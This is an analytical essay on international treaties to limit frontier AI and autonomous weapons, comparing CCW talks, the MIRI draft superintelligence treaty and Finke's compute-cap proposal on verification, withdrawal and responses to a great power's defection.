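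McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks some of the nuclear experience is useful. Scientists could alert governments to dangers, as nuclear physicists did, and a wide treaty could attach stigma to particularly dangerous kinds of AI. He also recommends a Cold War approach in which one power takes a modest step alone and presses others to match it. The American and Soviet pledges of 1991 suggest that this can work when both leaders already want cuts. McNamara suggests that the European Union, which has fewer military ambitions for AI, might go first. But the EU is behind in AI, so its restraint would give Washington and Beijing little reason to respond.

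McNamara accepts that the comparison has limits. Private companies lead AI development, many AI systems are easy to copy, and the technology affects almost every part of society. A stigma against "dangerous AI" would need a clear target, and governments would first have to agree on which of AI's many uses deserve that stigma.

Daley draws a narrower lesson, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers well-tested ways to think about inspections, secrets and false alarms, but some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win. A country that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has not accepted that. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each side gives notice of large training runs but can continue them. Even this would appeal to the leading country only if it doubted that its lead would last. Similar doubts led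 Defense Secretary Laird to support the ABM Treaty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares place more weight on shared danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its makers, so no government that understood this would want to win the race. If leaders believed this, T would fall below R and the temptation to cheat would largely disappear. But leaders in both countries would have to believe it at about the same time, on evidence that experts dispute. Those who didn't would see the others' restraint as an opportunity.

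A frightening accident might persuade both governments at once to accept limits. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 prompted the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline and ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water within a year. They failed to ban underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two countries went on testing underground for decades. A scare over AI could similarly lead to limits on the activity each side can see from outside, while competition continues in the rest.

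## How could an AI agreement be framed and written to survive a defection?

Campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to limit autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. These weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. The Red Cross fears that they can't distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. The talks on these weapons are the closest we have to a test of the humanitarian approach to limiting AI. So far they have produced wide support but no treaty.

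### Talks in which every state has a veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement whose weak rules on mines led campaigners to seek a separate ban. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule. The last weapon they banned this way was the blinding laser, in 1995.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. At the December 2021 review conference, most of them wanted to negotiate binding rules but couldn't get agreement to start. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts for "elements of an instrument", a text that could become a treaty if everyone later agreed to one.

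The group finished in September 2026. Its report affirms that armies need human control and judgment to comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, so rules based on it would mainly restrict use. By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, wanted to begin negotiations.

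The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*), and campaigners wanted the talks finished within a year. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines (KPBS, *Killer robots*, 2026).

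The compromise reached on 21 November gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". About 100 countries had backed binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). But the group still has to work by consensus, so the same few governments can block a treaty again in 2028.

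The positions of some other military powers are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in the Guardian, describes China as open to a new protocol and lists France and Germany among the states that prefer a non-binding agreement. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) had listed France and Germany among the countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules. China's support may also be limited, since in 2021 it backed new law only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to build them.

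### A treaty without the veto

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) proposed moving the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere. Willing states could negotiate on their own, as they did for cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could start the process by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. Just Security's *Cluster Munition Convention Offers Roadmap for New Autonomous Weapons Treaty* (May 2023) argued that the cluster munition ban had influenced even countries outside it. It cited the United States' having used cluster munitions only once since 2003 and NATO countries' refusal to send any to Ukraine. Less than two months later, the United States announced that it would send some.

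The campaign group Stop Killer Robots suggests a route within the CCW in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The group reads Article 8 as allowing 65 parties to call a negotiating conference without anyone else's consent. Seventy parties already support negotiations, so enough may be willing to call one. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could argue that any state can still veto the final text.

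A separate process could probably produce a treaty within a few years, without Russia, Israel or the United States. Its members would face much the same problem as members of the landmine ban. Autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build, and they can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operator. A country that expected a Russian invasion would have good reason to want them.

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard objects to treating a binding treaty as the only alternative to failure. States have agreed on smaller steps, such as a set of principles in 2019 affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. Smaller steps are easier to take, but a government can drop a non-binding guideline without giving notice or explaining itself.

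### Could the same route limit frontier AI?

A landmine ban does some good in each country that joins, because the country stops laying mines and clears old ones. If a hundred countries signed a ban on frontier AI training without the United States and China, it would mostly forbid things its members couldn't do anyway. Smaller states would matter if they supplied the countries leading in AI. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, and South Korea makes much of the memory AI chips use. If these three joined and stopped selling to non-members, they could slow development a good deal. But the treaty would then work as an embargo, and all three depend on American protection.

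The other difficulty is the lack of victims. The landmine campaign had survivors who could describe what had happened to them. Opponents of autonomous weapons can point to deaths caused by drones, although people still control them. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures cited by KPBS. The worst harm that critics expect from frontier AI hasn't happened, so their campaign has to rely on scientists' predictions.

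Several public appeals have nonetheless tried to make building the most advanced AI shameful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 more than 100,000 people signed another institute statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

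Polls suggest that many people sympathise:

- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it.
- In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, reported in early 2025, 60% of Britons favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.
- In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never exist. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

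Campaigners commissioned the last two polls, and none of the answers required respondents to give anything up. In surveys, Americans were less opposed to nuclear strikes when a strike offered a large military advantage, and opposition to superintelligence might weaken too if people thought China was about to build it. Finke (2026) also notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that data are sparse outside countries such as the United States and Britain. A stigma that constrained only democratic governments would put them in the position of the scrupulous state in the earlier model, whose rival can cheat every year.

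Stigma also depends on people being able to recognise the prohibited act. Anyone can see that a soldier has laid a mine, but a company that trains a very large model can deny, perhaps sincerely, that it is building superintelligence. A treaty could settle this by definition. Under one draft, members must assume that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Exceeding a technical limit would then count as the condemned act, though voters might not see it that way if the run was only slightly too large.

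### A ban with force behind it

That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it as an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The details below follow *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes itself as an illustration, calls its numbers guesses and admits that its writers are not well versed in international law.

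The preamble gives the prospect of everyone's death as the reason for the treaty, then makes the treaty's stability depend on members verifying one another's compliance. The result is a mixed treaty, closer in design to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the landmine ban.

The draft treaty's central limit is on training. No member may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 (2023). Further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency in advance and hand over the training code. Runs below 10²² are not overseen. More efficient methods would weaken a fixed cap over time, so the treaty lets the agency lower the limits and restricts research that would make AI more efficient.

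The chip rules give members 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sites the agency can monitor. Members must update a register of those chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The agency also monitors chip factories. Non-members can't normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

A council of 15 states makes the agency's political decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but no state has a veto. Eight votes are enough to order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host state must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

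If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members may also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These are a last resort and require credible evidence that a state is trying or intends to build superintelligence, but members may take them against non-members too. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation.

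This last part has a weak legal basis. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute whether it covers striking first. Members also can't authorise force against an outsider by agreeing on it among themselves. Unlike the landmine ban, the draft can't tolerate non-members, because its premise is that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A government that accepts the premise may think the legal objection unimportant, but a government that doubts the premise would be giving its rivals permission to attack.

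A member may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the usual condition in arms treaties. Before leaving, it must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disable them, under the agency's supervision, so that it does not leave with the means to do what the treaty forbids. After it leaves, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

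### Five years and a quick exit

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a less ambitious agreement, in which China and the NATO countries have signed a compute cap that wouldn't stop development. The cap is set at roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. He also assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so a violator mainly risks its reputation.

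He is mainly interested in how the limits should end. He examined the exit terms of a range of arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, and found none that specified when the treaty would have achieved its purpose. The terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early. For AI, he would like the cap to rise in steps as the danger falls, but nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. A panel of experts could judge it, though governments might resent the panel's power. A period without accidents would be easy to check but would show little about more powerful systems.

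He therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The weakness is that the limits would lapse if the members agreed on nothing. A member that wanted to be free of them could therefore reject every proposal, without breaking the treaty or giving notice. New START ended at its expiry date in much this way. Finke himself points out that companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

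### Whom does the notice period protect?

Finke's proposal would also let a member leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. He bases the four months on the danger that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the cap and begin to build a data centre. Members already have data centres and would only need permission to use them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Members that reacted at once could therefore start a larger run no later than the outsider could start its own.

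The answer changes if the rival is another member. Suppose two members give notice on the same day, but one has its data centres ready and the other still has to build them. The table shows who could start a large run first in each situation, assuming everyone learns of the danger immediately.

| Notice | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months | Other member builds in 4 months | Other member builds in 12 months |
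|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Together | Members, by 8 months | Together | The member that left, by 8 months |
| 12 months | Outsider, by 8 months | Together | Together | Together |

Short notice protects members against an outsider, but it also favours a better-equipped member that decides to leave. Eight months is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models. At present a member leaving looks like the more serious danger, because no country outside the United States and China is near the frontier, and the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft suits that danger better. The outsider Finke describes would become more likely later, as the cap loosened.

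One treaty could use both notice periods, letting members leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large site, and after 12 months otherwise. Members would have to trust the inspectors' judgement, and a member that wanted to leave quickly would have an incentive to exaggerate what an outsider was doing.

Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every capable state had joined, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since Japan ended it at the earliest date its terms allowed.

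### What inspectors could see

Under both designs, someone has to notice a forbidden training run. A gigawatt data centre is easy to spot in satellite images because it needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment and takes many months to build, but the images don't show what its chips are computing.

Inspectors would have more methods available inside a declared site. The MIRI draft lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and rerunning samples of declared work on the agency's own machines. Network traffic helps distinguish training from answering users' questions, because training usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly and answering questions doesn't. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical.

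Newer training methods blur the difference between training a model and serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes, so most of the computing goes into producing answers, much as it does when serving customers. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors who rerun samples would have to allow a margin that a careful cheat might exploit. None of these inspection methods can find undeclared chips. No two rival governments are known to have tried such a system on each other's data centres.

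How much inspectors can safely miss depends on the cap. The table is based on the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100 and the assumption that a training run achieves 40% of that.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft's threshold of 16 chips is reasonable by this measure, since a group that small would need years to exceed the cap. Large sites are the problem, because an operator of 100,000 chips could exceed the cap within a week by secretly diverting one in twenty. A cap a hundred times higher would give inspectors more than a year and a half to notice the same diversion. A low cap keeps capability further from the danger its supporters fear, but it requires an almost complete account of how chips are being used.

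Under the draft, if the agency can't tell what the chips at a site are doing, their owner must turn them off. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is drawing no power much more easily than they can confirm that it is only answering questions. But businesses and hospitals would depend on some of those chips, so inspectors would face heavy pressure to accept weaker evidence.

### A major power defects

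Suppose the United States and China have both joined an agreement, and one of them announces that it is leaving or is caught training above the cap.

If the agreement copied the landmine ban, a great power that gave notice of withdrawal would be free of its obligations after six months. The treaty would stay in force with a hundred or more other members, and its supporters could call that survival, but the remaining great power would be bound by limits that no longer applied to its only serious rival. It would probably give its own notice within days. The ban's procedure would also be too slow for a secret breach. The accused country would have 28 days to reply to a request for an explanation, and 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about that time.

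The MIRI draft is much faster. An accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, and the council can then send inspectors, who must get access within 24 hours. A disputed case could therefore reach an inspection in about a week. That could interrupt a month-long training run, but not a run that only slightly exceeded the draft's cap. It would also be too late if the developer had already finished and copied the model. The draft's listed responses include giving up hardware but not deleting the model.

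If the violator gives way, the other members have kept their limits and lost little. If the United States or China refused to surrender its chips, the remaining steps would be sanctions and then attacks on a nuclear-armed state. Other members might well be unwilling to take those steps, and the violator would know it. An announced exit leads to the same choice more slowly, because a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to spend its last 12 months in the agreement dismantling its data centres.

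The draft also doesn't give the injured power a lawful way to match the violator. That power would have to leave the treaty, which means giving up its own chips, or suspend it under the Vienna Convention, which normally takes three months.

If a member announced its exit, Finke's agreement would dissolve in an orderly way. The departing member could exceed the cap after four months, and other members that had promptly given notice could exceed it at about the same time. After a secret breach, the other members could impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, where both great powers have a veto, and then leave the agreement. Finke doesn't address withdrawals that other members consider illegitimate, so it is unclear what would happen if the violator disputed the evidence and called its accusers the defectors.

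In the earlier model, the MIRI draft reduces T, what a state gains from cheating, because other states may destroy the result. Finke's short exit raises S, the payoff for having complied while a rival cheated, because the victim can leave quickly. Both aims are sensible, but the MIRI draft depends on a threat that members may not dare to carry out, and the short exit makes it easy for one suspected breach to end the whole agreement.

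Neither text has a proportionate response between these two. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 offers a model for one. If inspectors confirmed that a member had carried out a training run over the limit, the other members could train up to that size for a fixed period, while every other rule stayed in force. The violator would lose its advantage without anyone having to bomb anything or leave the agreement. But for members that signed because they feared the systems themselves, this would mean responding to one dangerous model by building several more. The cap might also never come down again, since the London signatories never restored the tonnage limit they had raised.

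Members could also build the response to a defection into the machines. Finke mentions proposals under which members would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key. This could work within hours and without force. But it would also let one government shut down another's civilian services over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel, and it would have no effect on chips outside the system. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes in his proposal that it doesn't exist.
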